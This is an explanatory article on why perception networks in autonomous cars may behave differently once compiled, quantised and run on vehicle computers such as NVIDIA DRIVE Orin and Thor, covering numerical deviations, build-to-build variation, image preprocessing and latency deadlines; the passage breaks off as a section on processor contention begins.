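# How in-vehicle hardware affects the reliability of deep-learning perception in autonomous driving

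## From trained network to the computer in the car

Automated driving systems, and many of the assistance systems that brake or steer for a human driver, depend on deep neural networks to work out what surrounds the car. These perception networks turn camera, lidar (laser ranging) or radar data into a description of the scene, such as objects, lanes or free space. Engineers train the networks and do most of their testing on data-centre computers. They then convert each network to run on the target computer in the production vehicle, which has far less memory, power and cooling. Whether the data-centre test results still apply depends on how the conversion changes the network and how the hardware in the car behaves.

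### What the network computes

BEVFormer is a publicly documented perception network. According to NVIDIA's *BEVFormer Model Overview* (2025), it takes 450 by 800 pixel images from cameras all around the vehicle, the car's motion and the cameras' positions. It outputs labelled boxes around vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, traffic cones and barriers, each with a confidence score.

The network turns its input into output through a long chain of arithmetic steps called layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sums, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers that pass from layer to layer are called activations, and the network computes new ones for every camera frame. After the last layer, the software usually discards boxes whose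 confidence falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, it discards a pedestrian's box that scores 0.49 but passes one that scores 0.51 to the planner, the software that picks the car's path and speed.

NVIDIA distributes a version of BEVFormer already converted to 8-bit arithmetic. Its list of test hardware for this version contains five data-centre and workstation GPUs but no vehicle computer.

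### The steps of deployment

*Replay Pruning and Few-Bit Integer Inference for Hardware-Efficient Speed-Sign Recognition* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller camera network that detects speed-limit signs, from its training to its deployment on a Jetson AGX Orin. This board carries the industrial version of a chip that NVIDIA also sells for cars.

Developers first train the network in 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point arithmetic. Park and colleagues trained a compact detector of 1.77 million parameters, nearly all of them weights, on public road images and reserved frames from their own car camera for testing. They were already adapting the network to the target hardware at this stage. They replaced its smooth activation function with a simpler one because the original ran 2.8 times slower on the board's neural accelerator and lost about 17 points of detection accuracy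 there. They also removed 60% of the parameters and retrained the rest.

Developers then export the network from the training software to a file, commonly in ONNX, which NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* describes as a framework-neutral interchange format. The file contains the network's layers, their order and their weights.

The next step is quantisation, which means storing and computing the network's numbers with fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so the engineers have to decide what real number each one represents. Park and colleagues ran 200 training images through the detector, recorded the largest value in each block of activations, and set the integer scale to reach that value. If the largest value is 12.7, for example, one integer step is worth 0.1, and values between steps are rounded to the nearest one. The scale stays fixed in the product,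 so if a later scene produces larger activations than any of those 200 images did, they are cut down to the top of the scale.

A compiler turns the network into instructions for one particular chip. NVIDIA (2026) describes its compiler, TensorRT, in a developer guide for the car platform. TensorRT drops computations that don't affect the output, merges some operations and reorders others. For each layer, it times several ready-made routines on the chip and picks the fastest. The result is an inference engine. By default, an engine works reliably only with the GPU model and TensorRT version that produced it, so the engine that a test team ran on a data-centre GPU is usually a different program from the one in the car, even if both began as the same ONNX file. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), a paper on fruit detection, reports building each engine on the device that would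 run it and then measuring accuracy again "rather than assuming numerical equivalence" with the trained network.

On the target computer, a runtime library loads the engine, copies the weights into memory that the GPU can access, and reserves working memory for the activations. For cars, NVIDIA supplies a safety runtime, which is available only on the safety edition of the QNX operating system, and a proxy runtime for development platforms, which has no safety certification. A developer can therefore use the same engine and chip as the car but a different runtime library.

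In the car, the deployed model runs alongside other code that must shrink each camera image to the network's input size and turn the raw output into bounding boxes. In Park and colleagues' system, the detector took 2.06 milliseconds and the whole frame took 9.73, although the resizing and box decoding ran in Python, which production software would probably avoid. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), on traffic-sign recognition with a smaller NVIDIA board, reports that compiling both of its networks raised throughput by only 9.8%, because work outside the networks took up most of the time.

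The computer also usually runs several networks. The example application in NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Orin Development Platform* (2025) connects a camera detector and a lidar detector to the logic that applies the brakes, and the same software kit includes a recorder for sensor data. The reference vehicle in NVIDIA's *High-Performance In-Vehicle Computing for Autonomous Vehicles* has 14 cameras, nine radars, a lidar and 12 ultrasonic sensors, with two computers to handle them. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues point out in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) that networks on one accelerator compete for caches, buses and memory banks, which makes their running times more variable.

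### The target computer

Most of the work in such a computer happens on a system-on-chip, a single piece of silicon that holds several kinds of processor. NVIDIA's DRIVE Orin has 12 general-purpose CPU cores, which can run the operating system, planning, logging and the image handling around the networks. The networks run mainly on a GPU and two deep learning accelerators, which are less flexible than the GPU but use less power for the same work. A data-centre GPU normally has its own memory, but all of Orin's processors share one pool, so a process writing video to storage takes memory bandwidth away from the pedestrian detector.

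*NVIDIA Orin System-on-Chip* (Ditty, 2022) describes an isolated "safety island" on the chip, with its own input and output lines and four pairs of small cores. The cores in each pair run in lockstep, executing the same instructions so that a circuit can compare their results. The developer kit adds a separate safety microcontroller from another manufacturer. The island and the microcontroller handle control and supervision, and are far too slow to run the perception networks. Ditty puts the power of the car version of the chip at 50 to 60 watts with air cooling and 100 watts with liquid cooling.

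The current successor is DRIVE Thor. The figures below come from NVIDIA (2025), except those for Thor's CPU cores, which come from the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Accelerate Autonomous Vehicle Development with the NVIDIA DRIVE AGX Thor Developer Kit* (2025). They describe developer kits, and a carmaker's production computer may differ in memory, cooling and power.

| | DRIVE AGX Orin | DRIVE AGX Thor |
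|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | 12 | 14 |
| Rated 8-bit speed | 254 TOPS | 1,000 TOPS |
| Memory | 32 GB | 64 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 200 GB/s | 273 GB/s |
| Power of the kit | 200 W | 350 W |

From Orin to Thor, rated speed roughly quadrupled, while memory bandwidth grew by a little over a third. Thor's specification lists no deep learning accelerator, so a network that ran on Orin's accelerator has to move to the GPU.

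### What TOPS measures

TOPS stands for tera (trillion) operations per second, and it is the figure that chipmakers advertise. Qualcomm (2024), which sells competing chips, gives the usual definition:

TOPS = 2 × number of multiply-accumulate units × clock frequency ÷ 1 trillion

The factor of two is there because each unit does one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. Nobody has to run a network to obtain the number. When a developer on NVIDIA's forum, soohyung.zhang, in *About Orin SoC Performance*, asked where the 167 TOPS of Orin's GPU came from, an NVIDIA employee answered with a multiplication: a clock of 1.275 gigahertz, times 16 processor blocks, times 8,192 operations per block per tick. (The two accelerators supply the other 87 of the 254.)

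The employee added that the 8,192 operations are sparse. Sparse hardware gains speed by skipping zeros, and the common scheme requires two zeros in every group of four weights. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) equates 100 sparse TOPS with 50 dense TOPS, so a network without that pattern of zeros can reach at most half of a sparse rating. NVIDIA publishes both figures for the Jetson version of Orin, 275 sparse TOPS and 138 dense TOPS.

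The larger omission from the rated speed is memory bandwidth. At its rated speed and bandwidth, Orin can perform about 1,270 operations for each byte it reads from memory, and Thor about 3,660. A layer that does fewer operations per byte leaves part of the chip idle while it waits for data, unless the data are already in a cache. For example, NVIDIA warns that merging the features from several cameras into a single top-down map can become a bottleneck because it accesses memory irregularly. Measured peaks also fall short of the ratings. *Pagoda* (2025) reports that a Jetson AGX Orin reached 80% of its rated memory bandwidth and, in 32-bit arithmetic, only about a third of the rated speed that the paper cites.

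Even the number of operations in a network is a poor predictor of its speed. When Park and colleagues halved the arithmetic in their detector, its 16-bit running time fell by only 7%. One of their two 8-bit GPU builds took 3.91 milliseconds, against 2.79 for the 16-bit build, because the compiler had to add steps to rearrange data between layers. Qualcomm claims that its 100-TOPS automotive chip runs up to 30% more inferences per second than a rival's 138-TOPS chip. These results make the claim plausible, but Qualcomm's figures for the rival come from estimates or public data. Engineers can use TOPS to rule out a computer that is plainly underpowered, but not to establish that a given network will finish on time.

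### Three ways to miss a pedestrian

A wrong perception output has one of three root causes, all within the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification for AI in road vehicles (ISO, 2024). The planner cannot distinguish between them. For example, if a pedestrian crossing the road is missing from the list of objects, the planner cannot determine which cause is responsible.

A network may give a pedestrian carrying a mattress a low confidence score, such as 0.2, because its training data contained almost nobody like that. The software is running as its designers intended and the hardware is healthy, so the network would miss the same person in the data centre. This is a functional insufficiency, a limit of the function itself.

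If engineers use only bright daytime images to set the integer scales when they quantise the network, a pedestrian at dusk can produce activations so faint that they fall below half an integer step and round to zero. The deployed model then misses a pedestrian that the trained network detects. This fault is systematic, so every car with this build has it, and it recurs whenever the light is similar. Model Engineering Solutions' *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* explains that only a change to the design or the process behind it removes such a fault.

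In the remaining case, the design is sound, but a particle of radiation flips one bit in the chip while the network is processing the frame. This random hardware fault changes an activation, and the score drops from 0.8 to 0.3. Nobody can predict an individual fault, but Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* notes that such failures follow a probability distribution, so engineers can estimate how often to expect them. An error in an activation will probably not affect the next frame, but an error in a weight stored in memory persists until that weight is corrected or reloaded.

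An engineer who replays the recorded frame through the original network in the data centre can reproduce the miss with the mattress, but not the miss at dusk, which appears only with the deployed model. Replaying the frame through either model will usually not reproduce the bit flip, so the investigation may not find a cause.

### The inference from test to road

The inference that the car's perception meets its targets because the network met them in testing is valid only if five premises hold.

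1. The deployed model gives the same answers as the network that the engineers tested, or answers so close that no safety-relevant decision changes.
2. It gives them in time. A correct box around a pedestrian is of little use after the last moment at which the car could have braked.
3. It does so at every temperature and supply condition the car meets. NVIDIA rates the in-vehicle Thor kit for 0 to 45 °C and a steady supply of 9 to 16 volts, and a car in a northern winter starts well below the lower temperature.
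4. Hardware faults do not corrupt the answers unnoticed. Faults will occur; the premise is that the system detects or corrects them before they do harm.
5. All of this stays true after the software or the computer changes.

The list omits functional insufficiencies because the inference takes the test results as given, and the premises concern only whether those results carry over from the data centre to the road. If the tests never included a pedestrian with a mattress, the car could still miss such a pedestrian even if all five premises were true.

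These premises also depend on one another, so fixing one can undermine another. If a network misses its time limit with 16-bit arithmetic, a team may switch to 8-bit, and the outputs then need checking again. A hot chip lowers its clock speed to prevent overheating, so outputs that arrived on time in the laboratory can arrive late in hot weather. Because TensorRT picks its routines by timing them, a new release can compile the same layers differently, and the first two premises then need checking again even if the network hasn't been retrained.

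## Does the compiled network give the same answers?

The first premise is that the deployed model gives the same answers as the network the engineers tested. "The same" can mean three things. Two outputs are bit-identical if every stored bit matches. They are numerically close if they differ by less than a chosen tolerance, for example 0.001 in each confidence score. They are decision-equivalent if the software that uses them acts the same way on both, so that it keeps the same bounding boxes and the car brakes at the same moment.

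Bit-identical outputs are always close and lead to the same decision. Scores of 0.8000000 and 0.8000001 are close but not bit-identical. Scores of 0.95 and 0.75 are far apart, but both pass a threshold of 0.50, so they can be decision-equivalent.

Numerically close outputs can still lead to different decisions. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) gives the example of a clothing classifier that labelled one image "shirt" with confidence 0.50000011 on two Intel processors and "coat" with confidence 0.49999996 on an AMD processor. Finding an image this finely balanced takes a deliberate search.

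The premise requires only decision equivalence, but that is the hardest of the three to check. A short program can compare two files bit by bit, but comparing decisions requires knowing what the planner would have done with each output.

### Order of addition and fused operations

Two computers can produce different outputs from the same weights because they round after almost every step. A 16-bit floating-point number has 11 significant binary digits, so between 2048 and 4096 it can represent only even numbers. Suppose a chip has to add 2048, 1 and 1. If it works from the left, the first sum is 2049, which lies halfway between two representable numbers. The standard rule for ties rounds it to 2048, and adding the other 1 gives 2048 again. If the chip adds the two ones first, it gets 2, and the total is exact:

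(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, but 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050

One output of a layer can be the sum of thousands of products, and a chip divides that sum among parallel units. A chip with more units, or wider ones, groups the numbers differently and so rounds differently. Many chips keep the running sum in 32 bits, which makes the rounding errors much smaller but doesn't remove them.

Schlögl and colleagues ran trained image classifiers on 75 combinations of processor, core count and memory, all with the same version of TensorFlow. For a single network and image, they got up to 26 different outputs. On CPUs, the differences varied with the number of cores and with the vector instructions, which determine how many numbers a core handles at once. The differences rarely changed the predicted label, so they were not visible in ordinary accuracy figures.

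Fused operations also change the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it multiplies first, it rounds 5.6088 to 5.61 and ends with 0.01. A fused instruction rounds only once, at the end, and gives 0.0088. Similarly, when a compiler merges two layers, the numbers passed between them can stay on the chip at higher precision instead of being rounded to 16 bits and written to memory. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) lists such merged routines among the known causes of varying results. The fused result is usually more accurate, but it can differ from the one the engineers tested.

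### Repeat builds of the same network

Compiling the same network twice with the same compiler can also produce two different versions. Many camera networks consist largely of convolutions, layers that slide a small grid of weights across the image, and software can compute a convolution by several methods. The Winograd method, for example, saves multiplications by transforming the image data and the weights, and it rounds at several points along the way. Software usually times the available methods and uses the fastest, so a momentary delay on a shared bus can change which one it chooses. When Schlögl and colleagues ran one network on one image 33 times on the same GPU, the software used six different sequences of methods and produced four different outputs.

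TensorFlow made that choice at the start of each session. TensorRT makes it when it builds the engine, so a finished engine always uses the same routines, but a second build may use different ones. For *Demystifying TensorRT* (2021), Shafi, Rai and colleagues took several trained classifiers and built three engines from each one on each of two Jetson Xavier boards, the generation before Orin. They then compared the engines' labels on 60,000 images. Engines built on the same board disagreed on up to 497 images, or 0.8%, although some pairs agreed on every image. Engines from different boards disagreed on 288 to 485. The images seem to be the paper's artificially corrupted set, which is the same size, and labels would probably differ less often on clean images.

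The boards are not car computers, but TensorRT is also the compiler for the car platform of NVIDIA.

A follow-up by Shafi, Pandit and colleagues, *Repercussions of Using DNN Compilers on Edge GPUs*, repeats those counts for 16-bit engines and adds engines in full 32-bit precision. Most pairs of 32-bit engines still disagreed, on 85 to 347 images, so quantisation can't be the only cause. In the disagreements the team examined for one network, the two engines' probabilities differed by only 0.001 to 0.007. When the team made each new build reuse the routines recorded from an earlier one, every mismatch disappeared, which is good evidence that the choice of routines was the cause.

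The follow-up also tested two open-source compilers, AutoTVM and AutoScheduler, which compare each optimised routine with the original computation and reject it if the results differ by more than about 0.1%. Neither produced a mismatch between repeat builds, but builds that match each other can still differ from the trained network. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scored 78.82% before compilation and 76.72% with AutoScheduler, so at least 2.1% of the images must have been classified correctly before compilation and incorrectly afterwards.

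A carmaker can control variation between builds fairly easily by building one engine, testing that file, and installing the same file in every car with the same chip and software. If it rebuilds the engine after testing, the cars will run a different program from the one it tested.

### Quantisation

Rounding error starts at about the seventh significant digit in 32-bit arithmetic, but it can reach the second with 8-bit integers. If calibration finds that a layer's activations range up to 6, and the engineers use the integers from −127 to 127, each integer step is worth 6/127, or about 0.0472. An activation of 1.00 corresponds to 21.17 steps, which the chip rounds to 21, so the stored value is about 0.992.

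An error of 0.008 can be enough to remove a pedestrian from the detector's output. Suppose the last layer multiplies this activation by 5 and subtracts 4.98, and the sigmoid function converts the result into a confidence score. The trained network gets 0.02, a score of 0.505, while the deployed model gets about −0.02, a score of 0.495. If the threshold is 0.50, the software keeps the pedestrian's box in the first case and discards it in the second. Detectors often also delete one of two boxes if their overlap exceeds a set limit, so a slight shift in a box's position can also remove one of two people walking side by side.

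An 8-bit network can give different answers on different chips, even though integer sums are exact in any order. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) of the Korea Automotive Technology Institute ran one quantised ResNet-50 file, with the scales fixed inside it, on several processors and compared the labels on 1,000 images. Two ARM processors with the same integer routines agreed on all 1,000, despite having different boards and versions of the runtime software. Pairs with different routines agreed on only 958 to 965, including 961 for the GPU of a Jetson AGX Orin and the CPU cores on the same chip. These results contradict an earlier report, mentioned by Schlögl and colleagues, that integer arithmetic removes all deviations.

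The differences arise when the chip rescales the exact 32-bit total back to 8 bits. If one routine computes 21.4999 and another 21.5001, they store 21 and 22. In the example above, those integers stand for 0.992 and 1.039, so rounding turns a negligible difference into a full step, and the next layer takes the rounded value as its input.

Shin's 32-bit version gave the same label on all 1,000 images for every pair tested. Shin calls these results bit-identical but compared labels, so the results show only that the classifications matched. Shin also used just one unit of each device, and the agreement figures come from one classifier.

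Quantisation can also reduce accuracy, by an amount that is hard to predict from the type of network. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026), ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 66.5%, while a wider version of the same design lost only one or two percentage points. Yet the wider network had the largest fall of the four tested in AUC, which measures how well the scores separate right classes from wrong ones. Its scores had become less reliable even though it kept most of its accuracy, which matters in a car because the software compares those scores with a threshold.

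Quantisation can disable a detector when numbers of very different sizes share one scale. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), on measuring cucumbers with small computers, describes a quantised detector that returned no detections. Its last layer combined box coordinates and confidence scores into one block with a single scale. If the coordinates run up to 640 pixels, each step on that scale is about 5, so every score between 0 and 1 rounds to zero. Better calibration images can't fix this. Several recent detector designs, including YOLOv10 from the widely used YOLO family, combine their outputs in the same way.

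#### Bird's-eye-view and end-to-end networks

Bird's-eye-view networks such as BEVFormer merge their camera views with attention layers, which weight how much each part of the images contributes to each part of the top-down map. These layers appear to work poorly with 8-bit integers. *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (2026) tested a multi-camera network on warehouse scenes, using a data-centre GPU. Quantising the early image layers to 8-bit integers reduced accuracy moderately. Quantising the attention layers as well cut tracking quality substantially, and the average track lasted only 5.7 seconds. In a car, a broken track can make a pedestrian appear to be a new object with no history when the planner needs to know which way the person is walking. An 8-bit floating-point format, which has finer steps for small values, kept tracks about as long as before quantisation,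 though positions became slightly less accurate.

*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry benchmark for car computers that includes BEVFormer and UniAD, an end-to-end network that turns camera images into a planned path. Companies may quantise either network if it keeps at least 99% of the accuracy of the 32-bit reference. The minimum is 99.9% for two simpler camera networks. The designers say that they balanced safety against feasibility, but they settled on 99% because published versions in mixed 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic had scored between 99% and 99.9%. The 99% minimum therefore reflects what compression can achieve more than how much accuracy a car can safely lose.

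An end-to-end network outputs a path, so comparing boxes isn't enough. The original and compiled networks almost never produce identical paths, and engineers have to decide how far apart the two may be. For instance, they could require both paths to leave a cyclist the same minimum clearance.

### Unsupported operators and faulty conversions

Some chips cannot run every operation in a trained network. Engineers can replace an unsupported operation with a similar one, as Park and colleagues did with their activation function, or run it on another processor. The conversion software may also substitute operations automatically. Each of these changes the arithmetic, and using a substitute function also changes the mathematical function that the network computes.

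In Shin's study, a Qualcomm accelerator did not apply the scales in the quantised file. The network compiled and ran without an error message, but its accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005. A DEEPX chip rejected the same kind of file. Both chips worked when Shin used each manufacturer's own quantisation tool. Rejection is safer in principle than a silent loss of accuracy, though even a brief accuracy test would catch a drop this large.

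Moving a network from one training framework to another can also change its answers. Louloudakis and colleagues (*DeltaNN*, 2023) compared versions of the same image classifiers in different frameworks and found that, in the worst case, every label differed. An error that changes only a few labels is more likely to go undetected.

### The image before the network

Even a bit-identical network gives different answers if it receives different pixels. Suppose two programs halve the width of a camera image, one by keeping every second pixel and the other by averaging neighbouring pairs. If a bright post is one pixel wide, keeping every second pixel either removes it or leaves it at full brightness, depending on where it stands. Averaging always preserves the post, but at half contrast.

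Engineers could easily mistake a difference in image decoding for a hardware effect. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) loaded the same JPEG photos and the same classifier onto five phones with different processors. On 0.64% of the photos, some phones gave the right label and others a wrong one, because their JPEG decoders had produced different pixels from the same files. All the disagreements disappeared when the researchers used PNG, a format that decodes exactly.

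Camera processing had a much larger effect. When the team converted the same raw photos with two different programs, the network got 14% of the photos right in one version and wrong in the other. All cars of one model usually share a camera and its processing, so a carmaker should expect smaller differences between cars than the team found between phones. But results in the laboratory and on the road can differ in a similar way if the test recordings are compressed video and the network in the car receives uncompressed frames.

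Martínez Otero, Tellaeche and Hernández Melero (2026), in *Performance Analysis of the YOLO Object Detection Algorithm in Embedded Systems*, compared two complete toolchains on Jetson Orin boards: the detectors' usual Python software and code generated by MATLAB/Simulink, an engineering tool common in the car industry. Both used 32-bit arithmetic, so quantisation did not affect the results. They were tested on 400 consecutive frames from a driving simulator, containing 254 traffic lights.

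With the detector YOLOv9s, the usual software and the generated code each found 188 lights, missed 66 and raised 18 false alarms. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two covered together. At a threshold of 80%, the usual software still had 145 correct boxes, but the generated code had only 72. The generated code's boxes were therefore much less accurate, which would matter to any software that estimates an object's distance from the position of its box.

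A smaller detector, YOLOv8n, found 150 lights with 36 false alarms in the usual software, but 110 lights with no false alarms in the generated code. A stricter confidence threshold would also reduce both detections and false alarms. Each toolchain kept its own default settings for the steps before and after the network, so the experiment can't separate the effect of those settings from that of the generated network code. It does show that changing toolchains can reduce detections by about a quarter without reducing precision.

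Unexpected improvements deserve suspicion too. In *Demystifying TensorRT*, one classifier's error rate fell from 55% to 36% after compilation, and Shafi and colleagues suggested that compression had reduced overfitting. In their follow-up, the same type of network scored 71.96% both before and after compilation. Compilation is very unlikely to lower the error rate by 19 points, and a mistake in preparing the images for the uncompiled network seems a better explanation.

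### Average accuracy and individual cases

A team may argue that its deployed model is as safe as the trained network because the trained network was accurate enough to be safe and the team measured the same accuracy for the deployed model on the same test set.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because an average shows how many objects a model finds but not which ones. Suppose both versions find 9,500 of 10,000 objects:

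| | Deployed model finds it | Deployed model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network finds it | 9,400 | 100 |
| Trained network misses it | 100 | 400 |

The trained and compiled networks each miss 500 objects and score 95%, yet they differ on 200 objects. The compiled network misses 100 that the trained network detects, and detects 100 that the trained network misses. With the same scores, they could differ on as many as 1,000 if no object were missed by both. The engineers may have studied the trained network's 500 misses and concluded that the car could cope with them, but nobody has looked at the 100 new ones, which might be distant parked cars or children in front of the bumper.

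Measured cases follow the same pattern:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Inputs with different results |
|---|---|---|
| Five phones photographing the same pictures on a screen (Cidon and colleagues) | 59–64% | 14–17% |
| The same photos at three JPEG qualities (Cidon and colleagues) | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| ResNet-18 engines built on two Jetson boards (Shafi and colleagues) | about 33% on both | 0.6% |
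| 8-bit ResNet-50 on processors with different integer routines (Shin) | unchanged | 3.5–4.2% |

Cidon et al. counted a photo only if one version was right and another wrong, while Shafi et al. and Shin counted every label change. All four rows are for classifiers of everyday images, so the percentages don't apply to a driving network.

Rare objects make averages still less informative. *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) bases its detector on BDD100K, a driving dataset with about 714,000 labelled cars but only 5,000 riders. If compression made a detector miss 2,500 more riders, the share of all objects it found would fall by less than a third of a percentage point. Averaging separate scores for each class would reveal this loss, but would still hide one confined to riders at dusk, who rarely appear in a random set of calibration images.

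### When a difference is harmless

Most of these differences arguably don't matter. Small numerical errors change the network's answer only when the top answers are nearly tied, and in those cases the trained network was barely right or barely wrong to begin with. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* argues that, for medical images, a numerical difference is harmless as long as the leading answer is well ahead. Two findings by Shafi and colleagues fit this view. The probability gaps they measured were tiny, and engines that disagreed on the top label never disagreed when the test counted the top five.

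In driving, another reason is that the car sees the same object many times. Suppose a pedestrian's score rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.9 over one second as the car approaches at 50 km/h. If the deployed model's score is always 0.02 lower, it crosses the threshold about 0.03 seconds later, and the car travels less than half a metre in that time. If the score is 0.3 lower, the delay is half a second, or about 7 metres.

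The reply therefore holds for small shifts, but a team has to show that its own shifts are small. Cidon and colleagues found that confidence was low for most of their unstable photos, as the reply implies, but for a noticeable group it was very high on one phone and not on another. Those errors came from changes to the image, which can be far larger than rounding errors.

To show that the differences are harmless, a team would first have to run a back-to-back test, putting the same recorded drives through the original and compiled networks and listing every object on which they disagree. The list should give each object's class and distance, its score in both versions, and how many consecutive frames the disagreement lasted. Brief disagreements with scores near the threshold, scattered over distant objects, would support the claim that the differences are harmless, while disagreements that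 last many frames, involve high scores or concentrate on cyclists at night would count against it. The team could then feed both sets of outputs to the planner and check whether the car would have braked or steered differently.

Verification software can sometimes prove that small changes to an image won't alter a network's answer. But Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out that such methods analyse the theoretical network in full precision, while the deployment hardware and software change the arithmetic and often make it vary from run to run. A proof about the trained network therefore doesn't cover the inference engine in the car unless it also accounts for that engine's rounding.

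## Late answers: latency and deadlines

The second premise is that the deployed model gives its answers in time. A back-to-back test doesn't check this, because it compares the outputs of two versions of a network but not how long each takes to produce them. A network can therefore meet the first premise perfectly and still answer too late.

### Latency, percentiles and deadlines

Latency is the time from a sensor reading to the perception output. It changes from frame to frame, so one number rarely describes it. Suppose a detector processes 995 camera frames in 40 ms each and another five in 240 ms each. The average latency is 41 ms. The 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of the frames finish, is 40 ms, but the 99.9th percentile is 240 ms. High percentiles describe the tail latency, which is the latency of the slowest few frames. At ten frames a second, this detector has a slow frame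 about every 20 seconds, which a reader could not tell from the average or the 99th percentile.

Jitter is the variation in latency from one frame to the next, and it is harder to compensate for than a constant delay. If every output is 60 ms old, the planner can move each object forward by 60 ms of its estimated motion, but it can't do the same for a delay that is 40 ms on one frame and 240 ms on the next.

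A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it could take on given hardware, for any permitted input and any state of the caches and memory. It may be well above the longest time anyone has measured, and it excludes time spent waiting for other programs.

The deadline is the latest time at which an output is still safe to use, and it depends on the situation. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 30² ÷ (2 × 8), or about 56 m, to stop. If its cameras first detect a stationary lorry at 70 m, the car has about 14 m to spare, which it covers in 0.46 seconds. Perception, planning and the brake system have to share that time. If the cameras only detect the lorry at 60 m, they have 0.125 seconds to share. Engineers usually replace this varying deadline with a fixed time budget. A common budget for perception is 100 ms, the interval between scans of a 10 Hz lidar.

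### The cost of 100 milliseconds

At 30 m/s, a car travels 3 m in 100 ms. Suppose that braking on time would have stopped it just short of an obstacle. If the perception output arrives 100 ms late, the car starts to brake 3 m further on and reaches the obstacle with 3 m of braking still to do. Its speed at that point is

√(2 × 8 × 3) ≈ 6.9 m/s, or about 25 km/h.

Because impact speed grows with the square root of the delay, even a short delay raises it considerably. In 10 ms the car travels only 30 cm, yet the impact speed is already 8 km/h. Halving the delay from 100 ms to 50 ms lowers the impact speed only from 25 to 18 km/h.

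The example assumes a car with no margin. With 10 m to spare, the same delay would have done no harm, and most frames on most drives have a similar margin. A late frame does harm only when the margin is small. With some detectors, however, delays and small margins tend to occur together, because these detectors slow down in crowded scenes, where small margins are also more common.

### What offline accuracy leaves out

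An ordinary accuracy test runs the network on a recorded frame and compares the output with that frame's labels, however long the output takes. Two networks that produce the same outputs therefore get the same score, even if one takes ten milliseconds and the other takes ten seconds.

In 2020, Li, Wang and Ramanan proposed a test called streaming perception, which compares the true scene at each moment with the newest output available at that moment. If a car approaches a parked car 4.5 m long at 30 m/s and the newest output is 100 ms old, the detected box is 3 m from the parked car's current position relative to the moving car. Seen from above, the two rectangles share 1.5 m of a combined 7.5 m, an overlap of 20%. Under the usual rule that the overlap must reach 50%, a detection that was perfect for its own frame counts as a miss. Software can correct the parked car's box using the moving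 car's measured motion, but it can't add a box for a child who stepped into the road after the camera took the picture.

*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) tested in simulation how the output rate of end-to-end networks affects driving. When the rate rose from 1 to 20 frames per second, the driving score, which reflects route completion and collisions, rose by about 20%. The VAD network had steadier latency than UniAD but was more sensitive to delay, apparently because it drove faster. Deadlines may therefore need to be tighter for networks that drive faster.

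### Inference time and end-to-end latency

Published processing times often include only the network's own computation. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, measured how much time this leaves out, using a full-size test car with a safety driver. Their end-to-end driving models need much more computation than a pedestrian detector, and the computer had a workstation GPU, so the absolute times don't apply to a production car. The team set a deadline of 1.2 seconds from camera frame to finished plan and drove at no more than 4 m/s.

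Five of the six models met the deadline on inference time alone, but only three met it at the 95th percentile of end-to-end latency. DriveVA, one of the three that missed it, took 1.03 seconds to compute a plan, but its median end-to-end latency was 1.50 seconds. Most of the difference came from reprojecting, encoding and decoding images, preparing the input and publishing the result. Because each plan stays in use until the next one arrives, the current plan was typically based on an image 2.26 seconds old.

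Inference time in the car differed from the laboratory figure by more than 10% for three of five models, even with the same GPU model, weights and inputs.

On a 143 m route, the two models that missed the deadline finished none of their ten trips, while the three that met it finished 14 of 15. Missing the deadline can't explain all ten failures, because one of the two models missed it by only 4 ms and still failed all five of its trips. In a smaller experiment that isolates the delay better, Huang and colleagues delayed the plans of a model that had finished every trip. With an extra 0.5 or 1.0 seconds, it still finished all six trips, but with an extra 2.0 seconds, the safety driver had to take over on both trips. At 4 m/s, a car travels 4 m during a one-second delay. A car on a motorway covers that distance in 0.13 seconds, so this tolerance would not hold at higher speeds.

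The harm from a late answer also depends on what the car does while it waits. In one simulation, the model had a 500 ms deadline but needed longer, and the car repeated its last steering and speed command whenever a plan was late. It collided on 80 to 90% of routes. In another test, the camera image froze for up to 1 or 3 seconds at a time, but the model kept replanning with the car's current speed and position, and collisions stayed near their normal rate. Repeating an old command lets steering errors build up, whereas an old image does harm mainly if something new enters the scene during the freeze. That will seldom happen when freezes are random.

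Models built for a vehicle computer can be much faster. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that a model with 2 billion parameters takes 160 to 190 ms to turn pixels into a planned path on DRIVE AGX Thor. At 30 m/s, the car travels 5 to 6 m in that time. The model generates written reasoning only when a scene calls for it, which saves computation in routine driving but probably makes the model slower in unusual scenes.

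### Why times vary on the same computer

Heat aside, latency varies even at a fixed clock speed.

#### Contention for the processor and memory

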